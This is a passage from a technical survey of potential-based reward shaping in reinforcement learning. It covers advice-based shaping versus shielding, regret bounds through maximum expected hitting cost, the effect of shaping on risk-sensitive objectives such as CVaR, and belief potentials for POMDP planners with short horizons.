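In the first task, a robot swept a grid of rooms and a corridor, moving up to three cells per step and earning rewards for finding trash. The advice was to stay in the kitchen. When trash appeared only there, shielding did well from the start and shaping soon caught up, while the baseline learned much more slowly. When trash also appeared in the corridor, the shielded robot never found the trash there. The shaped robot learned to sweep the corridor too and reached a higher average reward. Results are averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

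In a harder version, trash appeared at a moving human's position with a 20% chance per step, and the advice was to keep the human in view. Shielding did best over 100,000 steps. Neither shaping nor the baseline reached the best average reward, because both kept taking exploratory actions and losing sight of the human. When trash also appeared in the corridor, the designers added advice to stay in the corridor. Shaping combined the two pieces of advice by adding their potentials, and it outperformed both other methods. Shielding could not enforce both pieces of advice, because no action satisfied both once the human left the corridor.

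The second task was cart pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The agent earned 1 per step if the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The cart could leave this range without a reset, so rewards were very sparse, and the baseline failed in most trials. Advice to stay within the range greatly improved learning under both shaping and shielding. When the advice gave the range as 2 units instead of 2.4, shielding was too restrictive, and the agent earned less than it did with shaping.

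The third environment was a 6 × 6 grid with a reward of 100 in one cell. The agent moved to a random cell after reaching the reward or after 100 steps without reaching it. The advice was to go only down or right, and the potential was 1 for those moves and −1 for the others. Shielding learned fastest when this advice was correct, but it failed to reach the best average reward when an added wall sometimes required another move. Shaping with the advice outperformed the baseline in both cases and did about as well as shaping with a potential based on distance to the goal.

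These comparisons are qualitative because Jiang and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final rewards. The curves support the narrower claim that a learner can benefit from imperfect advice without following it forever. The cart-pole tests suggest that the results are sensitive to the exact potentials, although Jiang and colleagues say they are not. When they multiplied the penalty for leaving the range by 1, 10 and 100, 100 gave the most improvement. Scale should matter if potentials act like starting estimates, because small differences have little influence on early choices and large errors take longer to unlearn.

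### Maximum expected hitting cost

Dai and Walter measure learning difficulty by regret, the reward an optimal agent would expect to collect over T steps minus the reward the learner actually collects. They study UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability and acts as if the most favourable combination were true.

An earlier bound on UCRL2's regret depended on the environment's diameter, which is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so an environment where every action earns the maximum reward can have the same diameter as one where good rewards are rare.

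Dai and Walter replace travel time with the reward the agent gives up on the way. If r_max is the highest possible reward and h is the number of steps needed to reach s' from s, the maximum expected hitting cost is

κ = max_(s, s') min_π E[Σ_(t < h) (r_max − r_t)]

The minimum picks the cheapest policy for each journey, and the maximum picks the most expensive journey. This cost limits how much more valuable one state can be than another. If s' were worth more than s by a larger amount, an agent in s could do better by travelling to s' and paying the cost. With S states and A actions, UCRL2's regret is at most

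34 × max(1, κ) × S × √(A T log(T/p))

with probability at least 1 − p.

The example has two states and r_max = 1. Every action gives a reward of 0.89 in the first state and 0.90 in the second. In each state, one action stays put and the other moves to the opposite state with probability 0.05. The best policy is to move to the second state and stay there, for a gain of 0.90. Moving takes 20 steps on average, so the expected reward lost relative to r_max is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 going from the first state to the second and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 going back. κ is the larger of these, 2.2, while the diameter is 20.

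Both actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so that reward does not show which action is better. Adding a potential of 0.1 in the second state and 0 in the first makes the immediate rewards differ. In the first state, trying to leave now earns 0.895 on average and staying earns 0.89. In the second state, trying to leave also earns 0.895 on average, and staying earns 0.90.

| Potential of second state | Cost from first to second | Cost from second to first | κ |
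|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| −0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

All three versions give every policy the same gain, so they have the same optimal policies, but their regret bounds differ. Tasks with the same optimal policies can therefore differ in how hard they are to learn.

### The factor-of-two limit

Shaping changes κ by at most a factor of two, provided that κ is finite and the best gain is below r_max. On a path from s to s', the shaping rewards telescope to Φ(s') − Φ(s), so the cost changes by Φ(s) − Φ(s'). The cost of returning changes by the opposite amount, so the round-trip cost stays the same. Let s and s' be the states for which the cost of getting from s to s' is highest in the original task. The round trip between them costs at least κ, so after shaping, one direction must still cost at least κ/2. Subtracting the potential reverses the shaping,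 so the same argument shows that κ cannot more than double.

The condition on the gain ensures that the minimum-cost policy reaches its target state. If an agent could earn r_max forever without reaching that state, a path that never ended could have a finite cost, and the potentials would not telescope to Φ(s') − Φ(s).

A designer may be unable to reduce κ by anything close to half. UCRL2 must be given the range of possible rewards in advance, and Dai and Walter require shaped rewards to stay within it. In the example, an agent that receives F on each transition gets 0.89 + Φ on entering the second state, where Φ is that state's potential. This reward cannot exceed 1, so Φ can be at most 0.11. The cost of that journey can therefore fall only from 2.2 to 2.09, a reduction of 5%.

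Halving is possible in theory if the reward in the second state is very close to 1. With a reward of 0.999 there, the return trip has a cost of only 0.02, and a potential of 1.09 gives both trips a cost of 1.11. But entering the second state would then give a reward of 1.98, which is outside the allowed range. The designer could stay within the range by giving the agent the average shaping reward for each action, about 0.05 for trying to leave the first state. Calculating that average requires the transition probabilities, which the agent is meant to learn.

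The theorem limits the change in a worst-case bound, but actual regret may change by more or less. A related bound on the number of samples grows with κ², so halving κ would reduce that bound by about a factor of four. Dai suggests in his thesis that shaping might have a greater effect on other algorithms or under discounting.

The cart-pole results fit that suggestion, since the baseline usually failed to learn the task while the shaped agent made substantial progress. UCRL2 already favors exploring states and actions with little data. Differential Q-learning has no such mechanism, so it probably depends more on the potential function to reach its first rewards.

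## Risk-sensitive objectives

Two policies can have the same expected return even if one occasionally ends in disaster. A risk-sensitive objective accounts for the spread of returns as well as their average. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) applies such an objective to a robot that learns to play badminton, where an aggressive hit may have a higher average return than a safe one, but a more variable return.

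If every episode starts in the same state, shaping lowers every return by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of policies under most common risk measures. The ranking can change if starting states have different potentials, if the agent aims for a fixed target return, or if the objective penalizes variation between individual rewards.

### Three measures of risk

Exponential utility, also called the entropic risk measure, gives a random return G the score

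(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

where a negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. For small λ this is approximately E[G] + (λ/2) Var(G), as Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, show. A risk-averse agent therefore gives up some expected return to reduce the variance.

A variance-penalized objective maximizes E[G] − k Var(G) for some k > 0. Ma, Yu and Satir (2019), in *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making*, also describe a version that uses the standard deviation and another that limits the variance.

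Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its CVaR at 50% is 0. When an outcome lies partly inside the worst fraction, only that part of its probability counts. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that designers use CVaR in safety-critical applications to prevent rare catastrophes.

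### A fixed starting state

If Φ is bounded and γ < 1, or if episodes end with a potential of zero, the shaping terms telescope to give G' = G − Φ(s0) for every trajectory from s0. The return distribution therefore shifts by −Φ(s0) without changing shape. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves the converse, that only potential-based shaping can shift every return from a state by the same constant.

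A risk measure ρ is translation equivariant if ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this as an axiom under the name "translation invariance", on the grounds that a sure payment carries no risk. All three measures satisfy it:

- Exponential utility has the same form as log-sum-exp, so it is translation equivariant too.
- Adding c raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged.
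- Adding c keeps returns in the same order, so the worst fraction contains the same outcomes, each higher by c.

Together, the two facts imply ρ(G') = ρ(G) − Φ(s0) for every policy. Since s0 is fixed, every policy's score changes by the same amount, so shaping preserves the policies' ranking.

Suppose an agent in state x chooses between a sure return of 4 and a gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The table shows both scores without shaping and with Φ(x) = 5.

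| Objective | Sure option | Gamble | Sure option, shaped | Gamble, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.2 | 4 | 2.83 | −1 | −2.17 |
| Return minus 0.1 × variance | 4 | 2.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| CVaR at 50% | 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

This argument uses only the telescoping proof. The Bellman proof is often unavailable because part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal by itself, as the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning (2020)* points out. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients (2026)*, the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the agent's history. The telescoping proof covers such policies too. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning (2023)* notes that, for some risk measures, an optimal policy may not exist among the policies it considers. Shaping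 still preserves the ranking of policies in that case.

A designer may use risk as a constraint instead of an objective. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) studies agents that optimize an expected total while keeping a risk measure within a limit. Shaping from a fixed start doesn't affect a limit on variance, but it does affect a limit on CVaR. If the designer requires a CVaR of at least 3 and Φ(x) = 5, shaping lowers the sure option's CVaR from 4 to −1, which is below the limit. The designer has to lower the limit to 3 − 5 = −2 to compensate.

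Shaping can also make the variance harder to estimate, even when it leaves the variance unchanged. Prashanth and Fu describe algorithms that learn the mean return and the mean squared return separately, then subtract the square of the mean from the mean square. For the gamble, this gives 50 − 25 = 25. With Φ(x) = 100, the returns are −100 and −90, and the calculation becomes 9050 − 9025 = 25. A 1% error in the mean squared return changes the variance estimate by 0.5 without shaping and by about 90 with it.

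If a time limit cuts an episode short, a leftover boundary term can also change the risk score. For exponential utility and CVaR, the score changes by at most d, the largest absolute value of that term. Both measures are monotone, meaning that raising some returns and lowering none never lowers the score. Each shaped return lies between G − d and G + d, where G is the original return, so the new score lies between the scores of G − d and G + d. By translation equivariance, these equal the original score minus d and plus d. A variance penalty has no such general bound because it is not monotone.

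### Shaping inside a CVaR algorithm

Algorithms for CVaR often use the formula

CVaR = max_y { y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)] }

For a fixed y, the agent minimizes its expected shortfall below y, which it can do with ordinary reinforcement learning if its state includes the reward it has collected so far. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out that the rewards in this enlarged problem are sparse, because the agent receives 0 until the end and then receives minus the shortfall.

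F only changes the running total, so adding it to the task's rewards does not make them less sparse. After t steps, the total is higher by γ^t Φ(s_t) − Φ(s0). For example, a policy that takes fewer risks once its total passes 8 needs a cut-off that depends on the state and time if it uses the shaped total. The same behaviours remain available, and the agent can subtract the difference to recover the original total.

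To give the agent earlier feedback, a designer can define a potential Ψ over the enlarged state, with Ψ = 0 at the end of the episode. The enlarged problem has no discount of its own, so the shaping reward is Ψ at the next state minus Ψ at the current state. For fixed y, the agent maximizes an ordinary expected return, so the 1999 theorem applies.

However, the search over y can then go wrong, because shaping lowers the agent's value by the starting value of Ψ, which may depend on y. In the example, the best policy for y = 4 is the sure option, with an expected shortfall of 0. The best policy for y = 10 is the gamble, with an expected shortfall of 5, compared with 6 for the sure option. If Ψ equals the optimal value, it starts at 0 for y = 4 and at −5 for y = 10. Shaping then raises the value for y = 10 from −5 to 0, so the formula gives 4 for the sure option and 10 for the gamble, whose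 true CVaR is 0. Adding the starting potential back before comparing values of y corrects the error.

Muni and colleagues address the sparse rewards with a different formulation of CVaR that gives a reward at every step. Its Bellman update is a contraction on bounded value functions, so it has a unique bounded fixed point.

### Random starting states

When the starting state is random, shaping can lower some returns more than others. This can change the shape of the return distribution, even though the expected return falls by the same constant, E[Φ(s0)], for every policy.

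Suppose an episode starts in x or y with probability one half each. In x, the agent has the same choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. From y, the return is always 5. If the agent takes the sure option in x, the worst half of its returns are 4s, so its CVaR at 50% is 4. If it gambles, the worst half is made up equally of 0s from x and 5s from y, so its CVaR is 2.5. The sure option is therefore better.

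Now let Φ(y) = −20 and Φ(x) = 0. Every return from y rises to 25, so the worst half contains only episodes from x. CVaR at 50% is then the mean return from x, which is 4 for the sure option and 5 for the gamble, so shaping has made the gamble the best policy.

| Objective | Sure option | Gamble | Sure option, shaped | Gamble, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 15 |
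| CVaR at 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Return minus 0.1 × variance | 4.48 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 3.75 |

The variance penalty fails too. Writing V^π(s0) for the expected return from the starting state,

Var(G') = Var(G) + Var(Φ(s0)) − 2 Cov(V^π(s0), Φ(s0))

The covariance depends on the policy. Here the gamble brings the average return from x closer to the inflated return from y. This reduces the variance between start states enough to offset most of the extra variance in returns from x.

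Random starts are common in practice. For instance, *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling (2014)* maximizes the CVaR of the total return with the starting state drawn from a distribution. The simplest remedy is to give every possible starting state the same potential k, a condition Skalse and colleagues call "k-initial". Every return then falls by the same amount, k, as with a fixed start. Alternatively, the designer can add Φ(s0) back to each episode's return before calculating the risk measure.

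Exponential utility is more robust. With random starts, its score is

(1/λ) log Σ_s P(s0 = s) exp(−λΦ(s)) E[exp(λG) | s0 = s]

Shaping multiplies the weight of each start by exp(−λΦ(s)) but does not change which behaviour is best from that start. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds (2022)* describes the property behind this. If one return distribution scores higher than another, moving probability from the worse to the better raises the score of the mixture. CVaR lacks this property. In the example, the sure option has the higher CVaR from x alone, but the order reverses when each option is mixed equally with a return of 25.

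Under exponential utility, a policy that is best from every start state therefore remains best after shaping. Such a policy exists in a finite MDP if the agent's choices can depend on the time as well as the state. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, which reduces the agent's effective risk aversion over time, so a policy based on the state alone may have to do worse from some start states to do better from others.

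Shaping can still change the full ranking of policies. Suppose λ = −1 and the start states x and y are equally likely. Policy P returns 2 from x and 0 from y, while policy Q returns 0 from x and 1 from y. P scores about 0.6 and Q about 0.4. Shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 changes the scores to about −1.3 and −0.6, so Q ranks higher. A policy that returns 2 from x and 1 from y beats both with or without shaping, but if the agent could represent only P and Q, shaping would change the optimum.

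Noorani and colleagues describe a duality that helps explain this. A risk-averse exponential score equals the minimum, over alternative trajectory distributions, of the expected return plus a KL penalty that grows as the alternative departs from the true distribution. The alternative can change how often each starting state occurs. Lowering every return from y by 2 makes y a worse place to begin, so the minimizing distribution starts there more often.

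Shaping preserves the ranking of policies even with random starting states if the agent is averse only to uncertainty about which environment it is in. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the expected return in each possible environment and then apply exponential utility across environments. If the starting-state distribution is the same in all of them, shaping lowers every expected return by the same constant, E[Φ(s0)], which does not change the ranking. The same holds for their version of CVaR, which averages over the worst environments instead of the worst episodes.

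### Fixed targets and utility functions

Even from a fixed start, shaping can change the optimal policy if the objective is not translation equivariant. Suppose the agent starts in x and maximizes its chance of a return of at least 3. The sure option always succeeds, while the gamble succeeds half the time. Setting Φ(x) = 5 subtracts 5 from every return, so a shaped return reaches 3 only when the original return reaches 8. The sure option now returns −1 and always fails, while the gamble returns −5 or 5 and still succeeds half the time, so the gamble becomes optimal.

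Subtracting Φ(s0) from the target fixes this and gives a target of −2 here. This also works with random starts if the potential subtracted in each episode is that of the episode's own starting state.

Ma and colleagues describe a related objective that maximizes the return the agent can reach with a fixed probability. This return is a quantile, and adding a constant to every return shifts a quantile by the same constant, so shaping from a fixed start state does not change the ranking of policies.

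The probability of reaching a target is one example of an expected utility, E[U(G)], where U is 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. Among smooth, strictly increasing utility functions, only linear and exponential ones are safe under every shift, provided that the agent may face any gamble over returns. To see why, rescale U so that U(0) = 0 and U(10) = 1, which changes no preference. For any m between 0 and 10, the agent is then indifferent between a sure m and a gamble that pays 10 with probability U(m) and 0 otherwise. If adding c to every return changes no preference, the agent must remain indifferent afterwards, so

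U(m + c) = U(c) + [U(10 + c) − U(c)] U(m)

Differentiating with respect to m gives

U'(m + c) = a(c) U'(m), where a(c) = U(10 + c) − U(c)

Here U' is the slope of U. A shift by c therefore multiplies the slope by the same factor at every return. Only slopes proportional to exp(λm) have this property. If λ = 0, the slope is constant and U is linear. Otherwise U is an exponential plus a constant. The same reasoning applies to any other range of returns.

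Suppose instead that the agent has logarithmic utility and must choose between a sure return of 4 and an even chance of 2 or 9. The table gives each option's certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would value equally, which Nass and colleagues write as U⁻¹(E[U(G)]). Shaping with Φ(s0) = 1 lowers the sure return from 4 to 3.

| Utility | Gamble, against a sure 4 | Gamble with shaping, against a sure 3 |
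|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| Exponential, λ = −0.5 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Logarithmic | 4.24 | 2.83 |

The first two certainty equivalents fall by exactly 1, so the agent's choice stays the same, but the logarithmic agent switches from the gamble to the sure option. A larger potential could make some returns negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis cite this difficulty with negative returns as a drawback of logarithmic and power utilities.

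Prospect theory, a model of human choice, has a similar problem. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, and people tend to be risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. With the reference point at zero, shaping with Φ(s0) = 5 turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 1. Moving the reference point down by Φ(s0) restores the original preferences.

### Risk measures applied at every step

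Another approach applies a risk measure to each transition instead of to the total return. Ma and colleagues write the resulting score as

R1 + ρ1(R2 + ρ2(R3 + …))

and call it a dynamic measure. Shen and colleagues develop a discounted version in which the optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = ρ[R(s, a, s') + γ max_b Q*(s', b)]

Here ρ replaces the expectation over next states and random rewards. Since the current state is known, translation equivariance lets Φ(s) move inside ρ, and the usual rearrangement gives

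Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = ρ[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q*(s', b) − Φ(s'))]

So Q* − Φ solves the shaped equation. The next state's potential is random, but it cancels before ρ is applied, so the argument doesn't require ρ to be linear.

The equation must also have only one bounded solution, which follows if ρ is monotone as well as translation equivariant. Shen and colleagues require both properties. If two value functions differ by at most d, the terms inside ρ differ by at most γd, and so do the outputs of ρ. Repeated updates therefore shrink any difference to zero. The same argument for a fixed policy gives V'^π = V^π − Φ, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies from every state.

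Random starts also interfere less with shaping when the risk measure is applied at each step than when CVaR is applied to the total return. In the example with starts x and y, an agent that applies CVaR at each step chooses in x without considering y, so Φ(y) = −20 does not affect that choice. If the designer averages the values of the starting states, shaping preserves the full ranking of policies. If the designer applies another monotone risk measure to those values, the ranking can change, but a policy that is best from every state stays optimal.

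The whole shaping reward has to be inside ρ because γΦ(s') depends on the next state. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning (2023)* applies a measure of transition risk to the values of possible next states. An implementation of this kind might keep rewards outside the measure and add the average shaping reward for each action. Suppose γ = 1 and the gamble in x leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, while the sure option leads to a state worth 4. Under CVaR at 50%, the gamble scores 0 and the sure option scores 4.

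Suppose the potential of each next state equals its value. The shaped next-state values are then all zero, so the risk measure applies no penalty. The average shaping reward is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the sure option, minus Φ(x) in both cases. The agent now maximizes the mean, so it gambles. Replacing γΦ(s') with its exact expectation leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged, but here it removes the agent's aversion to risk.

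*Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Kose and Ruszczynski, 2020) develops learning algorithms for dynamic risk measures and proves that the algorithms converge. The invariance result applies to the exact solution, so it does not guarantee that an approximation will be equally good with and without shaping.

### Transforming the temporal-difference error

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a simpler way to make a learner risk-sensitive in 2002. Their method changes the temporal-difference error, which under discounting is

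δ = r + γ max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)

Before updating Q(s, a), the learner multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse because negative errors change its estimates more than positive errors of the same size.

Shaping preserves this rule. If the shaped learner's estimates are lower by Φ, its error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q(s', b) − Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) = δ

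The potentials cancel before the transformation is applied, so a learner with shaping and a learner whose initial values include the potentials make the same updates given the same experience. This extends Wiewiora's equivalence to risk-sensitive learners.

With κ = 0.5, the value of the gamble between 0 and 10 converges to 2.5, where a positive error of 7.5 weighted by 0.5 and a negative error of 2.5 weighted by 1.5 cancel on average. With Φ(x) = 5, the gamble's value converges to −2.5 and the sure option's to −1, so the sure option is still worth 1.5 more.

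Shen and colleagues generalize the rule by replacing the two multipliers with an increasing function u. They prove that the learner converges to values at which E[u(δ)] equals a chosen constant, provided that the slope of u stays between two positive bounds, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates shrink suitably. Unlike a utility of the total return, u need not be linear or exponential, because it applies to the difference between an outcome and the current estimate, which does not change when a shift moves both by the same amount.

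*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning (2021)* argues that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule does not formally correspond to exponential utility, and proposes another rule to fix this. The objection is about which risk preference the agent has, and does not affect shaping.

Applying u to the reward instead of the error breaks the guarantee. Suppose an agent can wait at A or move through B to a goal worth 1, with the same multipliers, κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Without shaping, moving to the goal has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With Φ(B) = 2 and the other potentials zero, the shaped rewards along the path are 1.8 and −1, which u changes to 0.9 and −1.5. Their discounted total is 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.45. Waiting at A forever earns 0 with or without shaping, so shaping changes the agent's best choice from moving to waiting.

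Shen and colleagues compared the two learning rules as models of human behaviour. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game, making three linked decisions in each round. The researchers fitted each model to the choices and scored it with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Transforming the error improved the score by about 500 points over ordinary Q-learning, while transforming the reward improved it by only 23. The error-based rule, which is compatible with shaping, therefore described people's choices better in this experiment.

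### Risk penalties on single rewards

A designer who wants steady rewards may penalize how much they vary from step to step. Prashanth and Fu call this per-period variance and use it for average-reward problems. Shaping generally changes this variance, because the potentials cancel only when the rewards are summed.

Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, while another cycles between two states and earns 1.2 at every step. Each policy's score is its average reward minus 0.1 times the variance of its per-step rewards. Neither policy's rewards vary, so the first scores 1 and the second scores 1.2.

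If the two states in the cycle have potentials of 0 and 2, with γ = 1 in F, moving from the first to the second earns 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, and moving back earns 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. The gain is still 1.2, but every reward is now 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4 and the score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The steady policy, whose state has a constant potential, still scores 1 and becomes the better choice.

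CVaR fails in the same way when applied to single rewards. *Burning RED (2024)* applies it this way for average-reward agents, so that CVaR averages the worst part of the long-run distribution of per-step rewards. At the 50% level, the cycle's score falls from 1.2 to −0.8, while the steady policy's score stays at 1.

Shaping can also hide real variation in the rewards. If the cycle's true rewards were 3.2 and −0.8, potentials of 0 and −2 would make both shaped rewards 1.2. A good potential is likely to have this effect. By the Poisson equation, setting Φ equal to a policy's bias makes the policy's expected shaped reward in every state equal to its gain. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, all the variation disappears.

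The remedy is to calculate the penalty from the original rewards and add F only to the part of the objective that measures average reward. If the potential is bounded, shaping then leaves every policy's score unchanged.

Whether shaping affects a risk criterion depends on the criterion's formula, which may not match its description. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, for example, say that one earlier method considers risk only in individual rewards, but the formula they give uses the standard deviation of the summed rewards. Shaping does not change that standard deviation when the start state is fixed.

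The same distinction applies over a long run. Suppose the designer applies exponential utility or CVaR to the total reward over T steps and then divides by T. With γ = 1, shaping with a bounded potential changes every total by a bounded amount. Both measures are monotone and translation equivariant, so they change by no more than that bound, and dividing by T makes the change vanish as T grows. Shaping therefore preserves the long-run ranking even if the starting states have different potentials.

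## Potentials over beliefs

A robot that tests rocks with an unreliable sensor does not know which ones are valuable, so it cannot compute a potential that depends on the true state, but it can compute one that depends on its belief about that state. The 1999 theorem then applies again, because the robot's belief changes in the same way as the state of an ordinary MDP. However, the theorem assumes an unlimited horizon, and belief potentials are often used to help planners that look only a few steps ahead.

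### From hidden states to beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to an MDP. When action a leads to state s', the agent receives an observation o with probability P(o | s', a) but does not see s' itself. Its belief b gives the probability of each state, given everything the agent has done and observed. Bayes' rule supplies the next belief:

b'(s') = P(o | s', a) Σ_s P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

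The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. Suppose the robot's belief gives a rock a 40% chance of being good, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. After a reading of "good", the chance rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%.

The next belief depends only on b, a and o, and the probability of o depends only on b and a. Beliefs are therefore the states of a fully observed MDP, in which the reward for action a is the average of R(s, a) under b. Its Bellman equation is

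V*(b) = max_a { Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V*(b') }

Both proofs also work for the shaping reward F = γΦ(b') − Φ(b) when the agent's initial belief b0 replaces the starting state. A bounded potential therefore preserves the ranking of all policies. If there are finitely many states, any continuous potential over beliefs is bounded.

The hidden part of the state can also be the environment's dynamics. In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues apply potential-based shaping to agents uncertain about these dynamics.

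### What a belief potential can measure

Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) proposed what they describe as the first extension of potential-based shaping to online POMDP planning. Their paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, suggests three kinds of information that a belief potential could contain.

The first is the expected potential of the state, Φ(b) = Σ_s b(s)φ(s), where φ is an ordinary state potential. This lets a designer reuse a potential such as minus the distance to a goal, but it gives the agent no reward for gathering information. If an observation doesn't change the state, the possible new beliefs b' average to the old belief b. Because Φ is linear in b, the average of Φ(b') then equals Φ(b), whether the observation is precise or useless.

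The second is certainty, which the designer can measure by the negative of the belief's entropy. This potential is highest when the agent is sure of the state and lowest when all states are equally likely. It rewards observations that reduce uncertainty, but it assigns the same value to certainty that a rock is bad as to certainty that it is good.

The third is a preference ordering, which gives higher potentials to beliefs that the agent should reach first. For example, a designer might want the robot to be sure about every rock before it leaves the area. The theorem allows any bounded numbers that express this order, but their size may change how a planner with a short horizon behaves.

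Eck and colleagues developed this work further in a 2016 article. *Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) reports that the article describes four types of belief potential and proves that shaping preserves the optimal policy for infinite-horizon problems.

### Why convexity matters

The optimal value V* is a convex function of the belief b, meaning that its value at a mixture of two beliefs is never above the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. The value of a fixed plan, which specifies an action after each sequence of observations, is linear in b because it is the average of the plan's values from each state, weighted by b. V* is the highest of these linear functions at each belief, and the maximum of linear functions is convex.

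Many planners rely on this structure. They store a list of vectors, each giving the value of some plan from every state, and estimate V*(b) by averaging each vector under b and taking the largest result. A reward that is not convex over beliefs can produce a value function that no such list represents exactly.

Fischer and Taş give another reason to use convex potentials. V* and convex measures of information are both usually higher when the agent knows more, so such a measure is a reasonable guess at V*. They reject the variance of the belief as a measure because a belief with two very narrow peaks far apart contains a lot of information but can have arbitrarily large variance.

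A convex potential does not always keep the shaped rewards convex, because F subtracts Φ(b), and subtracting a convex function can destroy convexity. Eck and colleagues state that the shaped rewards do stay convex, so planners that need convexity still work. Suppose Φ = |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a rock is good. This potential is convex, but with γ = 0.9, an action that changes nothing and reveals nothing earns F = −0.1 × |2p − 1|. This is not convex, since it equals −0.1 at p = 0 and p = 1 but 0 at p = 0.5.

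The designer can avoid this by leaving the rewards unchanged and starting value iteration from Φ instead of zero. After H rounds, the result is the shaped value with Φ(b) added back, and it stays convex because Φ and the original rewards are convex. Expected state potentials don't have this problem because both the potentials and their average shaping reward for each action are linear.

### Planning a few steps ahead

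An online planner chooses its next action while it is operating. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) describes such methods as computing a good local policy at each decision step. The planner considers possible actions and observations for the next H steps, takes the best first action, updates its belief and plans again. A small H saves time, but the planner can miss rewards that lie further ahead.

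Shaping changes the score of an H-step plan to

E[r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1)] − Φ(b0) + γ^H E[Φ(b_H)]

All plans share the term −Φ(b0), but they can end in different beliefs, so the last term can change which plan is best, which is the purpose of shaping here. The potential acts as an estimate of the return after the horizon. If Φ = V*, even a one-step planner acts optimally.

The invariance theorem does not protect such a planner from a bad estimate. However, if Φ is within ε of V* at every belief, an agent that replans at each step loses at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. *On The Sample Efficiency Of Abstractions And Potential-based Reward Shaping* (2024) also analyses the bias that a finite horizon introduces under shaping.

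Suppose a robot stands beside one rock, which has a 40% chance of being good, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10, sampling a bad or already sampled one gives −10, and exiting gives 10 and ends the episode. Checking the rock gives 0 and always reveals whether it is good. The best policy is to check the rock, sample it if it is good, and then exit, which has an expected return of 12.24. Let the potential be 12 when the robot is certain whether the rock is good, and 0 when it is uncertain or has exited.

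| Steps ahead | Behaviour without shaping | Return | Behaviour with shaping | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exits at once | 10 | Checks, samples if good, never exits | 3.6 |
| 2 | Exits at once | 10 | Optimal | 12.24 |
| 3 | Optimal | 12.24 | Optimal | 12.24 |

Shaping corrects the planner's mistake with a two-step horizon but creates a worse one with a one-step horizon. With one step, once the robot knows that the rock is bad, exiting is worth 10, but checking again ends the plan in a belief worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 after discounting. The robot makes the same comparison at every step, so it keeps checking. With two steps, the discounted value of that belief falls to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, which is less than 10, so the robot exits.

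An expected state potential has a different weakness, which is that it gives the planner no reason to prefer checking the rock over doing nothing. Let φ be the value when the rock's quality is known, which is 19 for a good rock and 10 for a bad one. Checking then has a one-step value of 0.9 × (0.4 × 19 + 0.6 × 10) = 12.24. Doing nothing has the same value, because checking doesn't change the expected potential.

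Eck and colleagues tested their method on RockSample, a standard benchmark in which an agent moves around a grid, checks rocks from a distance, samples them and exits. The rewards are the same as in the example above. The planner searched every sequence of actions and observations up to its horizon, first without shaping and then with each of three potentials:

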